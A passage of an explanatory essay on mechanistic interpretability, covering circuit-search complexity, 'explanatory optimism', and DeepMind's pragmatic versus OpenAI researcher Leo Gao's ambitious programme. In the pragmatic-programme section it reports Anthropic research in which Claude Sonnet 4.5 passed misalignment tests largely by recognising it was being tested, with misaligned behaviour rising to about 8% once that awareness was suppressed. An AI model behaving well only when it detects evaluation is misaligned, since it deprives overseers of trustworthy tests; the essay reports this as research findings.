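These intractability results are for the worst case. Some very awkward networks are enough to make a problem intractable, and the networks that training produces may be much easier. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is intractable in the same sense. But nobody has shown that trained language models are easy cases, and an automated search that usually works can miss a smaller circuit without any sign that it has done so.

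Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest searches are fast. One looks for a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. Suppose a network gives the right answer with all 144 heads and the wrong one with none. A researcher puts the heads in any order and tests the first 72. If these work, the next test uses fewer heads, and if they fail, it uses more. After about eight tests, the researcher has a circuit that works but fails without its last head, although many of the other heads may be unnecessary.

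This is far less than the smallest circuit, but a theory may not need the smallest one. Researchers identified the Name Movers by testing what they do, without proving that no smaller set of heads would suffice. The later *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites the complexity results, develops an automated circuit search with provable guarantees.

### Explanatory optimism

Even a search that always succeeded might return algorithms that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they succeed on data they weren't trained on. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

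There is a reasonable case that the field can reach a general theory. The world contains regularities, and training data reflects them. A network that does well on new data must have learned some of those regularities, and anything regular can be described more briefly than by listing every case. For example, an equation and a starting point are enough to give a pendulum's position over time. A network that has only memorised random data contains no such structure, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

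However, a short description isn't always understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A network could compress its data using concepts that no human has. They also accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and the principle guarantees nothing about those networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott's rare cases may belong in this category.

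The evidence from small networks is mixed. People can follow the method that networks use for modular addition, but about half of the card-shuffling networks still lack a full explanation. The principle is very hard to refute as a general claim because its supporters can always reply that someone will eventually explain the remaining networks. It works better as a reason to keep looking, and researchers can test it by choosing a specific set of networks and counting how many can be explained.

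Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that explaining a network may not explain the product built around it. For example, a group of models working together can behave in ways that are hard to predict from one model, just as a flock's behavior is hard to predict from one bird. A general theory of network mechanisms would therefore be only part of a theory of how AI systems behave.

### The pragmatic programme

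Such difficulties led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, headed by Neel Nanda, to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (published around the start of December 2025). Nanda had already given up hope of a full account by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. The summary of that interview describes a more modest goal of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time.

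The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem in current models that should show whether the work is making progress. The researchers try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's group subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The group had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

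This result was valuable because it exposed a problem that ordinary testing had missed, but it required very little understanding of how the model recognises tests. That makes the 8% harder to interpret, because subtracting a direction could cause some bad behaviour as a side effect. The DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a central difficulty in such work.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but couldn't tell what a better score meant. It learned more by using them on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were poor at helping models unlearn information, for example, but good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

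Some readers objected that this approach would discourage basic science. One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and would have achieved less if they had worked only on ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that interpretability methods take extra effort, yet on practical tasks they compete with simpler methods that don't try to explain anything. The field then keeps the methods that perform best on those tasks, whether or not they produced any understanding.

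### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not the team. He argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who understands why the method works is more likely to know when it will fail. He compares relying on a method without understanding it to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away, which often leaves the real fault in place.

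Gao also argues that ambitious research does have good ways to measure progress. Researchers can test whether a written explanation of a feature predicts its activations well enough to replace them, and whether a circuit still works when everything outside it is disabled. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so there is plenty of room to improve.

Gao's main evidence is his team's work on circuit sparsity, in which they train small language models with most weights set to zero. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has 1,664 channels, 64 in each head. In the sparse models, his team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

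Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test. They disabled everything outside a circuit using averages over all the training text, which carry much less information about the task than the averages over similar sentences that Wang and colleagues used. But Gao's team built their models to be interpretable, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models contain circuits this simple. Gao adds that randomly chosen components of the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

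A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the details needed for one question isn't enough, because a reliable answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would change it. Self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even an approximate version of this difficult. The commenter also asked what would make the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settled for an approximate version.

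The two programmes overlap despite their names. The DeepMind team accepts that ambitious work might succeed and calls it one bet among several. It also accepts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, including predictions that could turn out to be false. Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make errors would qualify. The programmes disagree mainly about what counts as progress before the work has a practical use. Gao would count a more faithful circuit, while the DeepMind team wants to see what the circuit lets someone do.

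Gao's approach is better suited to building a general theory than the pragmatic approach, because someone who only needs to control a model can stop once a method works. The pragmatic approach can still provide difficult tests and show which explanations are useful. Anthropic's study of a possible global workspace in Claude combined the two approaches, since its theory led to a training method that improved the model's behaviour.

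Neither programme had displaced the other by late 2026. Barez and colleagues include both among six current approaches in the field, alongside studies of how models learn and attempts to automate interpretability or have models explain themselves. Gao hopes researchers will eventually build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which had about 117 million parameters. That goal is still far off. When the AlgZoo collection appeared in January 2026, nobody had yet interpreted the models in it, which each have fewer than 1,500 parameters.
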